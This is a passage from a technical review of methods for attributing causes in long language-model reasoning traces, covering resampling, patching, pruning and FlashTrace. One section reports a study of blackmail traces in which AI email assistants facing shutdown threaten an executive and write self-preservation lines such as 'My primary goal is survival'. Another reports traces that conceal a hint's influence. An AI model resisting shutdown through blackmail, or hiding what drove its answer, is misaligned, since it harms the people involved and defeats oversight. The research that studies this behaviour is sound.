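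4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

Their score, counterfactual importance, is

importance = D_KL[p(answer | different sentence) ‖ p(answer | original sentence)]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose 90% of rollouts reach the right answer with the original sentence and 40% do with a different one, and the remaining rollouts all give the same wrong answer. The importance is then 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75.

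The third step matters because the model often writes nearly the same sentence again. Without this filter, a sentence that the model almost always writes would look unimportant, because the two sets of rollouts would hardly differ. But the filter can leave very few rollouts. If an answer occurs half the time, the standard error of its estimated frequency is 5 percentage points with 100 rollouts and 16 with ten. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their score becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten rollouts remain.

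### Which sentences matter

Sentences that state a plan or express uncertainty, including backtracking ("Wait, I made a mistake"), had the highest counterfactual importance. Recalled facts and calculations scored lower, although calculations are the most common type, at about a third of all sentences. Bogdan and colleagues found the same pattern in R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

In one trace, the model has to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It starts by multiplying five digits by four bits, which gives 20, but the right answer is 19 because the leading zero doesn't count. The likelihood of a correct answer falls over several sentences until sentence 13, the most important in the trace, where the model suggests converting the number to decimal first. Of the five alternatives to this sentence that the paper lists, only the two that propose converting the number led to the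 right answer.

An older approach, which takes less compute, ranks sentences by interrupting the model after each one and making it answer immediately. When Bogdan and colleagues tried this, calculations had the largest effect, and sentence 13 no longer stood out. A calculation changes what the model can answer immediately, but an earlier plan may have made that calculation almost inevitable. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) also picks out calculations, by masking parts of a trace and measuring how far the probability of the answer drops. In an analysis of 13,737 spans, calculations were 11 times over-represented among those it rated critical. These rankings are compatible with the resampling results, because a calculation can be necessary for the answer even if the model's course was decided elsewhere in the trace.

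### Checks based on attention

Bogdan and colleagues also looked inside the model and found "receiver heads", attention heads through which later sentences concentrate their attention on a few earlier ones. These heads attended most to sentences that state plans, express uncertainty or check earlier work, and little to calculations. This partly matches the resampling results, but in those results sentences that check earlier work had low counterfactual importance. Across sentences, receiver-head attention correlated only weakly (0.22) with the effects on later text measured by resampling.

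Disabling the receiver heads gave weak evidence that they matter. On a set of 32 problems, the intact model was right 64% of the time. Disabling 512 of its 1,920 heads reduced accuracy to 28% when they were the strongest receiver heads and to 37% when they were mostly random heads from the same layers. With 256 heads disabled, the two conditions differed by four points, well within the margin of error.

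The third method blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how the predicted probabilities change at every later token. The later text stays as written, so this is a fixed-text effect. Its correlation with the resampled effects was positive in 19 of the 20 real traces but averaged only 0.20. For sentences fewer than five apart, the correlation rose to 0.34, as expected if short-range effects are mostly direct. Random variation between rollouts lowers these correlations, and blocking a sentence puts the model in a situation that did not occur in training, so the weak agreement has more than one possible cause.

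*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, a more accurate fixed-text method. It removes one sentence at a time, runs the model over the remaining text, and records how much less likely each later sentence becomes. In the bulb example, removing the slip would make "the caretaker starts with 74 bulbs" less likely, revealing a link that a test of the final answer alone would miss. However, the drop in probability doesn't show what the model would have written instead.

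On grade-school maths problems, AttriCoT scored 3% to 19% higher than the stronger version of Thought Anchors' attention-blocking method, depending on the model. The test removed the sentences that each method ranked highest and measured how unlikely the original later text became. A high score therefore shows that a method predicts effects on fixed text, but not that it would predict effects when the model regenerates the later text.

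### What resampling costs

A trace of T tokens with 30-token sentences, close to the average in Thought Anchors, has T/30 sentences. Each needs 100 rollouts. A cut near the start leaves almost the whole trace to write and a cut near the end leaves almost nothing, so if the rollouts are about as long as the text they replace, they average T/2 tokens:

generated tokens = (T / 30) × 100 × (T / 2) = (5/3) × T²

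A 4,500-token trace has 150 sentences and requires 15,000 rollouts averaging 2,250 tokens, or about 34 million tokens. A 30,000-token trace has 1,000 sentences and requires 100,000 rollouts averaging 15,000 tokens, or 1.5 billion tokens. The second trace is 6.7 times as long, but its rollouts use 44 times as many tokens.

The following illustrative times assume that one GPU running the 8-billion-parameter model generates 2,500 tokens a second in total, over a batch of rollouts.

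| Trace length | Sentences | Rollouts | Generated tokens | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33 | 3,300 | 1.7 million | 11 minutes |
| 4,500 | 150 | 15,000 | 34 million | 3.8 hours |
| 30,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1.5 billion | 170 hours |
| 200,000 | 6,667 | 670,000 | 67 billion | 7,400 hours |

At 30,000 tokens, exactly patching every layer at every position takes 480 GPU-hours and scores 960,000 nodes. Resampling takes about a third as long but scores only 1,000 sentences. AttriCoT needs only one forward pass per sentence, for a total of about 30 seconds on the 4,500-token trace and half an hour on the 30,000-token one.

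The figures for long traces are probably too low, because generation slows down as the text grows. For every new token, the GPU reads the rollout's whole key-value cache, which takes up about 16 gigabytes near the end of a 30,000-token trace. Only four such rollouts fit on an 80-gigabyte GPU next to the model's weights, and reading all that memory takes about 27 milliseconds and produces one new token per rollout. At about 150 tokens a second, the 1.5 billion tokens would take 2,800 GPU-hours. Sharing keys and values between heads, or storing the common beginning of the rollouts only once, recovers much of the lost speed.

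The difference in outcome rates between two sets of 100 rollouts has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, and halving that error takes four times as many rollouts. This is a particular problem if a long trace reaches its outcome through many influences that are each too small to detect.

### Ideas that return after removal

When researchers delete a sentence from a model's reasoning, the model may express the same idea a few sentences later, because the prompt and the earlier reasoning still lead to it. The outcome then barely changes, and the deleted sentence looks unimportant even if the idea is essential.

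In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measure resilience, the number of times they have to intervene before an idea stops reappearing. They resample from the sentence that expresses the idea and search the new text for the closest match to that sentence. If the match is close enough, they cut the text there and resample again. They stop when no close match appears or they reach a set limit.

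They also propose a stricter score, called counterfactual++ importance:

importance++ = D_KL[p(answer | no similar sentence anywhere afterwards) ‖ p(answer | original sentence)]

The original score requires only that the replacement sentence be different. The stricter one uses only rollouts in which the idea never comes back.

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to an agentic scenario that Anthropic researchers had published. In it, a model working as a company's email assistant reads emails showing that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him. Macar and colleagues took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, and generated 100 rollouts per sentence. Another language model classified the outcomes.

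Self-preservation sentences in the traces, such as "My primary goal is survival", had little measured effect on the blackmail, although a reader might conclude that they caused it. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, and they were the easiest sentences to remove, with resilience scores of about 1 to 4. Sentences that formed a plan, such as emailing the executive about the affair, had higher importance. The original score had rated all types of sentence about equally.

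The low score for self-preservation is informative, because a model can write a threatening email without first stating that it wants to survive. The high score for plans is less surprising, because it is hard to write a blackmail email without any sentence resembling a plan for blackmail. Most rollouts that lack such a sentence will therefore also lack blackmail. Macar and colleagues present the self-preservation result cautiously, since they changed only the text and a model could have a goal that it doesn't write down.

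The stricter score probably becomes harder to use as traces grow, because a longer continuation gives an idea more chances to return. Fewer rollouts will then qualify, and each return requires another round of resampling.

### Sentences the model would not have written

A researcher can also insert a sentence instead of removing one, for example a sentence that expresses doubt. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences written by hand, by other models, and by the same model in other traces. The average effects of these sentences on the rate of blackmail were near zero. The researchers also resampled the model at the same point until it wrote a sentence with the intended meaning itself. These resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

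The table shows how often the text immediately after the insertion continued as if nothing had been added. The whistleblowing scenario is a second test of whether a model exposes private information.

| Source of inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, other trace | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
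| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In the two scenarios, the model ignored its own sentences least often, but in mathematics it ignored them most often and handwritten ones least. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections may depend less on context. Their argument against handwritten edits is therefore well supported for decisions like those in the scenarios, but it doesn't hold for every kind of reasoning.

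### Influences that the trace doesn't mention

Resampling can also help trace an influence the model never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a trace in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt and generated 100 rollouts from the first sentence of the trace, 100 from the first two sentences, and so on.

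The model chose the hinted answer more often when given more of the trace, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint seems to have biased many small choices about which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, and no single sentence accounted for its effect. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted traces. The experiment resembles activation patching, but it moves text rather than activations from one run to another.

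Another experiment spread the rollouts over many traces. Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job. For each résumé and each version of the candidate's name, the researchers collected 500 traces, generated one rollout from each sentence, and grouped similar sentences. The average over a group can be precise even though a single rollout reveals almost nothing about one sentence. For one résumé, sentences like "He's bilingual in English and Spanish" lowered the rate of invitations by 5.9 percentage points, perhaps because the skill had nothing to do with the job. The method estimates the average effect of a type of sentence, but it doesn't explain why a particular trace ended as it did. It also requires hundreds of traces in which similar sentences recur.

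### Criticism and follow-up work in 2026

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, argue that Kullback–Leibler divergence is the wrong measure of importance. It has no sign, so it cannot show whether a sentence moved the model towards an answer or away from it. It can also be large when probability merely shifts from one wrong answer to another. They object to the filter for different sentences as well, because it leaves almost no rollouts when the model nearly always writes the same thing. Their alternative comes from reinforcement learning:

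advantage = P(chosen answer | step kept) − P(chosen answer | trace cut before the step)

The chosen answer can be the correct one or the one the model originally gave. A step that raises the probability of that answer from 52% to 94% has an advantage of 0.42. In one trace on a geometry problem, a sentence suggesting an error in the coordinates of a point had this effect. An earlier sentence suggesting an error in the problem setup had no effect, although the two sentences read almost alike.

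Advantage can also miss a step that the answer depends on, because any calculation the model would always carry out has an advantage of zero. Du and colleagues accept this because they want to know where a trace changed course, not which steps the answer logically requires.

Du and colleagues also address a statistical problem that grows with length. If a researcher tests each of 1,000 steps separately at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will look important by chance, and correcting for this makes real effects harder to detect. They instead treat the probability of the outcome as constant over stretches of the trace and look for the points where it jumps. This combines rollouts from neighbouring steps, so 50 rollouts per step were enough. They count a step as consequential if there is at least a 95% probability that it changed the outcome's probability by more than ten percentage points.

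Such steps made up only about 2% of the total in Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode off, and even less with it on. Steps that express uncertainty were often consequential in correct answers, as Thought Anchors would predict. But in reasoning mode, calculations were often consequential too, although they had scored low in Thought Anchors. The two studies differ in model size, how they divide the text and the measure they use, so it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

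Reading the trace is a poor substitute for resampling it. Du and colleagues asked language models to identify the consequential steps from the text alone, and the best model reached about a ninth of the maximum score that measurement noise allowed. Models trained for the task did much better on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but still did poorly on those that ended in a correct one.

Du and colleagues also found that only 15% of traces had a consequential step when the prompt contained a misleading hint, compared with 58% without it. The hint stayed in the prompt, so the model could read it in every rollout, and the answer was often settled before the reasoning began. This result is compatible with the gradual influence that Macar and colleagues found, because they removed the hint, which exposed the influence that had passed into the text.

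Limited compute constrained all of this work. Du and colleagues excluded reasoning-mode traces of more than 600 steps, 19% of the total, because they lacked the compute to resample them. Macar and colleagues name the compute required as their main limitation and consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it runs.

### Combining regeneration with patching

Resampling shows which sentences changed the outcome, but not which activations produced them. In *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which are trained dictionaries of features, to patch features between two runs on the same maths problem. One prompt contained only the problem, and the other put three worked examples before it. They tested Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B and limited prompts to 256 tokens.

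Moving features from the run with examples into the run without them usually made the correct answer more likely in the larger model, but the effect was unreliable and often negative in the smaller one. Chen and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting gives sufficiently large models more interpretable internal features that influence the answer.

The experiment doesn't test a chain of thought that the model wrote. The worked examples were the same for every problem, and they showed the model the expected form of an answer as well as how to reason. Patching randomly chosen features often worked better than patching the features that differed most between the runs. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that useful information is widely distributed, but it could also mean that the patch carries something more general than reasoning.

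They also patched only the residual stream at layer 2, at the last token of the prompt. They acknowledge that this doesn't trace causes through the reasoning process. It doesn't show which earlier steps mattered, how information passed between them, or whether changing an activation at one step would have led the model to write different steps afterwards.

To answer the last question, a researcher would have to patch a node and then let the model continue generating text. For the 30,000-token transcript, patching each of the 960,000 layer nodes and generating 100 rollouts per node, averaging 15,000 tokens each, would take about 1.4 trillion tokens. At 2,500 tokens a second, that is 160,000 GPU-hours, or about 18 years on one GPU. Patching only one layer, at the last token of each sentence, would reduce this to about 170 GPU-hours, but the researcher would have to choose the layer in advance.

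## Can grouping or searching over positions reduce the number of interventions?

A researcher can cut the number of patched runs a hundredfold or more by patching positions in groups and searching only within the groups that have an effect. In a 30,000-token text with ten important positions, this search takes about 250 runs instead of 30,000. It works only if a group's effect is close to the sum of its members' effects. That assumption fails when a fact appears more than once, which is common in long texts.

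### Patching whole sentences

The simplest way to reduce the number of runs is to patch all the tokens of a sentence at once. The 30,000-token transcript has about 1,000 sentences of 30 tokens, so patching each sentence at each of the 32 layers takes 32,000 runs and about 16 GPU-hours, compared with 480 GPU-hours for single positions. Patching 50 steps of an agent's work, each 600 tokens long, takes 1,600 runs and less than one GPU-hour. If the units have a fixed size, though, the number of runs still grows in proportion to the length of the text, so the scaling exponents stay the same.

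Patching a clause as one unit hides where in the clause the effect occurs. In the sentence about John and Mary, patching "John gave the bag to" as one unit restores every vector that differed between the two texts, so recovery is exactly 1 at every layer. A sweep over clauses therefore cannot show the effect moving from the changed name to the last word around layers 7 and 8, because both positions are in the same unit. Opposite effects within a unit can also cancel, as they can when a circuit method adds up an edge's scores over all positions.

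### Searching in blocks

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues described two ways to recover the resolution lost by grouping. Their Blocks method patches fixed groups of nodes, then tests individual nodes, starting with those in the groups that had the largest effects. Their Hierarchical method combines the blocks into larger blocks and works down from the largest.

Suppose that at one layer, ten of the 30,000 positions have similar effects in the same direction and the others have none.

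- **Fixed blocks:** She patches 600 blocks of 50 positions. At most ten blocks have an effect, and testing their 500 positions singly brings the total to 1,100 runs. Much larger blocks would mean more single tests, and much smaller ones would mean more blocks.
- **Repeated halving:** She patches each half of the text, splits any half that has an effect, and continues down to single positions, which takes 15 rounds. The first four rounds take at most 2, 4, 8 and 16 runs. Each of the other eleven takes at most 20, because no more than ten blocks can have an effect. The total is at most 250 runs.

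The table gives the same calculation for ten important positions at three lengths.

| Tokens | One run per position | Fixed blocks | Repeated halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 runs, 41 seconds | 200 runs, 8 seconds | 150 runs, 6 seconds |
| 30,000 | 30,000 runs, 15 hours | 1,100 runs, 33 minutes | 250 runs, 7 minutes |
| 200,000 | 200,000 runs, 1,900 hours | 2,830 runs, 27 hours | 310 runs, 3 hours |

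With repeated halving, the number of runs grows with the logarithm of the length, so total compute grows only slightly faster than the compute for a single pass. Searching the transcript at all 32 layers takes about 8,000 runs, or 4 GPU-hours. She should search each layer separately, because a residual-stream patch in a higher layer overwrites any change a lower-layer patch made at the same position.

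In practice, positions rarely have an effect of exactly zero. If each unimportant position shifts the output by about 0.001 in a random direction, a block of 15,000 shifts it by about 0.12, which is enough to hide a position with an effect of 0.1. Starting with smaller blocks reduces this problem but takes more runs.

Kramár and colleagues recommended Blocks for a single pair of long prompts when patching every layer at every token would take too many runs. Blocks measures effects directly, so it doesn't rely on gradient estimates, which may be unreliable for whole layers. However, Kramár and colleagues left testing it on long contexts to future work, and the closest later tests remove passages of text instead of patching activations.

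### Patching random subsets

A third method from the same paper patches a random set of nodes in every run. Each node belongs to the set with probability p, so one run may patch thousands of nodes. The estimate for a node is

estimated effect = average effect of runs that patch it − average effect of runs that don't

The other nodes are equally likely to be patched in both groups of runs, so their contributions cancel on average if the effects are additive. Every run also provides evidence about every node.

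If each of the ten important positions in the example has an effect of 1 and p is one half, the standard error of each estimate is about 0.125 after 640 runs, which take 19 minutes. A cut-off of 0.5 lies four standard errors from zero. The positions above it would include all ten important ones and, by chance, about two others, which exact patches would show to be false positives. This method takes more runs than repeated halving, but no run depends on the result of another, so a laboratory can do them all at once.

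Small effects are a problem here too. If each of the other 29,990 positions had an effect of 0.05 in a random direction, she would need about 5,400 runs for the same precision. Most of the noise would then come from the unimportant positions, and the number of runs would again rise almost in proportion to the length of the text.

Random subsets suit averages over many prompt pairs better than blocks do, because each run can use a different pair, while a block search has to start again for every pair. Kramár and colleagues also use random subsets to check AtP*, by patching subsets of the nodes it ranked low and calculating an upper limit on the largest effect it could have missed. This limit assumes that the nodes' effects add up, so it may be wrong if they don't.

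### Removing sentences from the context

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, apply random subsets to text. They want to know which sentences in a context led a model to make a particular statement, and proceed as follows:

1. Keep or remove each sentence at random, with equal probability.
2. Record the probability that the model gives to its original statement, and convert it to log-odds.
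3. Repeat this with other random selections.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present, and use its weights as the sentences' scores.

The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same procedure to individual tokens and explains that it can work with fewer removals than there are sources because a model often relies on only a few sources for a given passage.

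In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and 32 random removals were enough for an accurate fit. At 30 tokens a sentence, that context would have roughly 3,000 tokens. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the effect of removing both was nearly the sum of their separate effects. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested two models on news summaries, questions about Wikipedia articles, and questions that require several documents, with up to 1,000 examples of each. Scores from 32 removals consistently matched or beat those based on attention, gradients, text similarity, or removing one sentence at a time, and using up to 256 removals could improve them further.

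For the 30,000-token transcript, 256 random removals would take just over three minutes, since each leaves only about half the text to process. The experiments don't show that 256 removals would be enough for 1,000 sentences. Removing half of an agent's transcript would also leave some tool results without the commands that produced them, and the model might treat the result quite differently. The measured effects are fixed-text effects, since the model's statement stays as originally written.

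Hierarchical search has been easier to test on text than on activations. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) removes one paragraph at a time and measures how much less likely the model's original answer becomes. It keeps the paragraphs whose removal lowers that likelihood most, joins them into a shorter context, and removes one sentence at a time from that. If the transcript's 1,000 sentences form 50 groups of 20, and two groups remain after the first stage, the first stage takes about 90 seconds and the second about two seconds. Removing each sentence in turn from the full text would take half an hour.

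Liu and colleagues tested whether the effects of removing a paragraph's sentences one at a time add up to the effect of removing the whole paragraph. For Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA, whose questions require information from several Wikipedia pages, the sum of the sentence effects had a correlation of 0.97 with the paragraph effect. This is good evidence that paragraph scores can guide the search on such questions. However, when most paragraphs are irrelevant, a high correlation can depend on a few very influential ones, and the comparison doesn't show whether effects add up across paragraphs.

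Liu and colleagues also replaced the 70-billion-parameter model with smaller ones from the same family to compute the scores. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with the large model's, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88. Combining smaller models with grouping and cached keys and values could make scoring 300 or more times faster. However, they judged accuracy mainly by agreement with the large model's scores from removing one sentence at a time. If removing single sentences misses something important, the faster method can miss it too and still agree closely with those scores.

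To handle long contexts, *TracLLM* (2025) adds a guided search to existing attribution methods, partly because scores such as Shapley values take too much compute to calculate. A Shapley value averages a passage's effect over many combinations of other passages. One proposed use of TracLLM is tracing a successful attack back to the text that caused it.

### When the same fact appears twice

Suppose an agent starts a server with the port number 8081, which appeared in a configuration file and again in an error message 10,000 tokens later. The probability that the model writes "8081" might change like this:

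| Text removed | Probability of "8081" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% |
| Configuration file | 97% |
| Error message | 97% |
| Both | 2% |

A researcher who removes one passage at a time finds almost no effect. The two passages' separate effects add up to 2 percentage points, but removing both together has an effect of 96 points. Hierarchical search can fail in the same way. If the passages lie in different halves of the text, removing either half has little effect and the search stops. If they lie in the same half, removing that half has a large effect, but the effect disappears in the round that separates the passages.

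Random removal does much better here. When p is one half, the error message is also missing in half of the runs that remove the configuration file, so the average drop in those runs is 48.5 points. In runs that keep the file, the average drop is 0.5 points. The estimate for the file is the difference, 48 points, and the error message gets the same estimate. But if each run removes only 1% of the text, both passages are rarely missing together, and the estimate falls to about 2 points.

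She needs large sets to find repeated information, which is the opposite of the usual advice about p. Kramár and colleagues show that, under a simple model of interactions, the bias of the random-subset estimate is proportional to p, so small sets are better for predicting the effect of a single patch. Even large sets fail once there are many copies. If the port number appears ten times, removing half the text at random removes the other nine copies in only one run in 512. She could delete every occurrence of "8081" together, but only if she already suspects that the number matters and can recognise paraphrases of it.

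Individual effects can also add up to more than the combined effect. If the agent needs a host name from one file and a port from another, removing either file may make the command impossible. Each file's score then equals the full effect, so the two scores add up to twice the effect of removing both.

### Interactions between components

The same problem affects patches inside the model. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the effect of patching a group always splits into two parts:

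group effect = sum of single effects + sum of interactions among every subgroup of two or more

For ten components, there are 1,013 possible interactions, including 45 between pairs. Measuring each component separately reveals none of them.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured interactions between attention heads in GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompt pairs for the indirect-object task. Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the known circuit with values from a sentence that had no repeated name lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, which could not happen if every head helped and the effects simply added up. Replacing the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been replaced, because those heads then pushed the model towards the wrong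 name.

A head's effect can change when other heads are disabled. One backup head had an effect of 0.05 in the intact model and 0.31 once the main copying heads were disabled. Another went from harming the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. A search that dropped components with small effects in its first round would miss the first of these heads.

How much components interact depends heavily on how closely the two texts match. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction between a component and the rest of the model can be large only if the patch changes the activations substantially and the later layers respond nonlinearly. Without such interactions, noising and denoising would rank components identically. On subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ in one singular or plural word, the two rankings of GPT-2 small's heads had a correlation of 0.996. On the indirect-object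 task without a repeated name, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Swapping one word of a long transcript is therefore more likely to produce additive effects than deleting whole passages. However, these experiments used short prompts and patched each head at all positions at once, so they don't measure how distant positions in a long text interact.

According to Vaidvanathan and colleagues, only searching over combinations of components is guaranteed to account for every interaction, and this is not feasible in current models. Researchers can check a less exhaustive search in a single run by patching all the components it rejected. A large effect shows that the search missed something, but a small one doesn't rule out effects that cancel.

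### Cutting attention links

A researcher can remove most of the attention links between positions and study what remains, instead of testing the positions themselves. Draye and colleagues do this by training the model further. They give every link a gate that opens or closes depending on the query and key, and they penalise the expected number of open gates. The training procedure adjusts the penalty to keep the model's prediction error close to a chosen target, set just above the original error.

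After this training, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention links and OLMo-7B used 0.44%. In activation patching on short prompts, reproducing 90% of the model's preference for the correct answer took up to four times fewer heads and up to a hundred times fewer edges than in the original models. The training sequences had only 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo. The smaller circuits also describe the retrained models, which may not work the same way as the originals.

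The saving on long texts depends on how the share of open links changes with length. At 512 tokens, 0.44% is about one link per token in each head. If that share stayed constant, the number of open links would still grow with the square of the length. At 30,000 tokens, it would reach 66 per token in each head, or about 2 billion in total for a model with 1,024 heads. If each token kept only one link per head, the number would grow in proportion to length, and the total would be about 30 million.

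*Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) prunes attention without retraining the model. It divides the text into blocks of 32 tokens, and for each block of queries, each head keeps only the k blocks of keys with the strongest attention scores. To find those blocks without calculating every score, the algorithm divides the keys into k large branches, discards the weakest parts, splits the rest and repeats. For a text of T tokens, its running time grows as T log T and its memory use in proportion to T. A second search finds the smallest k at which the model still produces the same two consecutive tokens as it did before pruning. For the 30,000-token transcript, this second search would take about ten passes.

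Rosser and colleagues removed 97% to 99% of the links in reasoning traces of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With Gemma 3 1B, they hid a short passage in texts of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and could remove 90% to 96% of the links before the model failed to retrieve it. These tests stop at 20,000 tokens, although the researchers present the approach as a way to analyse million-token contexts. In a separate test at fixed pruning levels, retrieval of passages near the end began to fail above 8,000 tokens. They attribute this to keeping the same number of blocks, k, for every position, because later positions have more blocks and so lose a larger share of them.

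The pruning is itself an intervention, because the model produces its output without the removed links. If the two tokens stay the same, the remaining links, together with the unpruned residual stream and MLPs, are sufficient to produce them. That doesn't show that each remaining link is necessary, or that the model would have written the rest of a 10,000-token trace the same way.

On a 1,000-token text, Rosser and colleagues found that retrieval succeeded when each block of queries kept six blocks of keys and failed when it kept three. They subtracted the links kept at three from those kept at six to show possible routes from the hidden passage to the answer. At least some of the extra links must matter, but the comparison doesn't show which ones. Searching for the smallest k also favours dropping duplicates. If a fact appears twice and one copy is enough to produce the two tokens, the pruned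 pattern may include only that copy, even if the original model used both.

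## Can a whole reasoning trace be attributed in one pass?

A researcher can estimate in roughly one pass how much each earlier token contributed to a whole reasoning trace, by treating all the trace's tokens as a single target. FlashTrace, a method from 2026, does this for 5,000 generated tokens in under 20 seconds, while the fastest token-by-token method takes over 38 minutes. The scores are estimates from an ordinary run of the model, and most of the evidence for their accuracy comes from much shorter traces.

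### Explaining one token at a time

Token attribution divides the credit for an output among the tokens before it. Most methods explain one output token at a time, so explaining M generated tokens in a context of N tokens takes on the order of M × N operations. When the reasoning trace makes up most of the context, M grows with N, so the work grows with the square of the length.

*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlashTrace and compares its speed with that of seven older methods, using a 100-token prompt and 5,000 generated tokens on five NVIDIA A800 GPUs with 400 gigabytes of memory in total. The fastest older method at that length, information flow routes (IFR), took 38 minutes. If the time kept growing with M × N, IFR would need about 23 hours for a 30,000-token trace.

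A single backward pass from the summed log-probability of the whole trace avoids this growth, but it weights every sentence equally, including those the answer didn't depend on.

### How reasoning absorbs credit

In the example about light bulbs, the model writes "Taking 20 from 74 leaves 54" and then "The answer is 54". A method that measures only direct influence attributes the answer mostly to the sentence just before it. That fairly describes where the model got the number, but it doesn't show which parts of the question mattered.

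Pan and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a task that scatters variable assignments, such as X2 = X1, through irrelevant text. Qwen3-8B answered once directly and once after reasoning, and was right both times. With reasoning, the share of credit that went to the model's own tokens rose from about 80% to over 90%. When the researchers ranked only the prompt's tokens, the share of known key tokens in the top 10% fell from 26% without reasoning to 9% with it.

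A random ranking would recover 10% on average, so the scores had become useless for finding the evidence. The ranking left out the model's own tokens, so the prompt's smaller share of the credit cannot explain the fall by itself. The scores must also have ranked the prompt tokens less accurately.

The measurement comes from a single example, and the paper is inconsistent about which attribution method produced it. The main text names AttnLRP, which passes relevance scores backwards through the network, while an appendix names a method that masks parts of the input. But the paper's larger tests support the general finding. On four versions of the variable task, AttnLRP and IFR recovered only 14% to 25% of the key tokens.

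### Scoring a span

FlashTrace takes its basic score, proximity, from earlier work on IFR. Suppose y is the vector at a target position after an attention layer, and z is what one source token added to it. Then

proximity = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − z‖₁)

where ‖y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in y. The score measures how much smaller y would be without z. If y is (3, 1) and z is (2, 0), removing z reduces the sum from 4 to 2, so the proximity is 2. If z is (−2, 0), removing it makes the vector larger, and the score is zero.

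To score a span of target tokens together, FlashTrace runs the model over the text once and then does the following at each layer:

1. Add up the vectors at all the target positions to get one vector, Y.
2. For each head and each source token, add up the attention weights that the target tokens give to that source.
3. Multiply the source's vector by this total to get Z, its contribution to the whole span.
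4. Calculate the proximity of Z to Y, and rescale the scores so that they are comparable between layers.

The third step works because a head's contribution from source j to target i is an attention weight times a vector, and the vector depends only on j. If three target tokens attend to a source with weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the source's total contribution is 0.6 times its vector. FlashTrace therefore computes and compares each source vector once per head, however many target tokens there are.

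For a model of width D, the work per layer falls from about M × N × D operations to N × (M + D). With 5,000 target tokens, a 100-token prompt and a width of 4,096, this cuts the work by a factor of about 2,250. FlashTrace was measured to be 130 times faster than IFR, so most of its running time must go on other steps. The M × N term remains, but each of its operations is now a simple addition. The method is linear in context length, as Pan and colleagues describe it, only while the target is short compared with D.

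Adding the vectors before scoring them also changes what the score measures. If a source pushes two target tokens in opposite directions, its contributions can cancel in the sum, even though each contribution would have scored highly on its own. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this but did not see it harm their results.

A more general limitation is that FlashTrace assigns credit to positions, regardless of what information the vectors there hold. A full stop whose vector summarizes its sentence would get credit for the whole sentence. This may be one reason why, as Pan and colleagues report, formatting and connecting words sometimes receive more credit than their meaning justifies.

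### Passing credit back to the prompt

Scoring the answer as a span makes attribution faster, but most of the credit still goes to the reasoning. FlashTrace therefore repeats the calculation with the reasoning as the target. It weights each reasoning token by its credit from the answer, so sentences that didn't contribute to the answer have little effect. Each round of scoring is called a hop.

If ρ₁ is the share of credit that goes to the reasoning in the first hop, and ρ₂ the share in the second, a prompt token's final credit is

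final credit = first hop + ρ₁ × second hop + ρ₁ρ₂ × third hop + …

The following made-up scores for the light-bulb question show how this works.

| Hop | "Seven boxes of 12" | "Uses 20" | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, from the answer | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Second, from the reasoning | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

After the first hop, the number of bulbs used looks three times as important as the number of bulbs in the boxes. The second hop distributes the 0.80 that went to the reasoning:

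- "Seven boxes of 12": 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.37
- "Uses 20": 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.23

The order is now reversed. The remaining 0.40 is on the reasoning, and a third hop would pass some of it back too. Pan and colleagues stop after the second hop in their main experiments.

### Time and memory on longer texts

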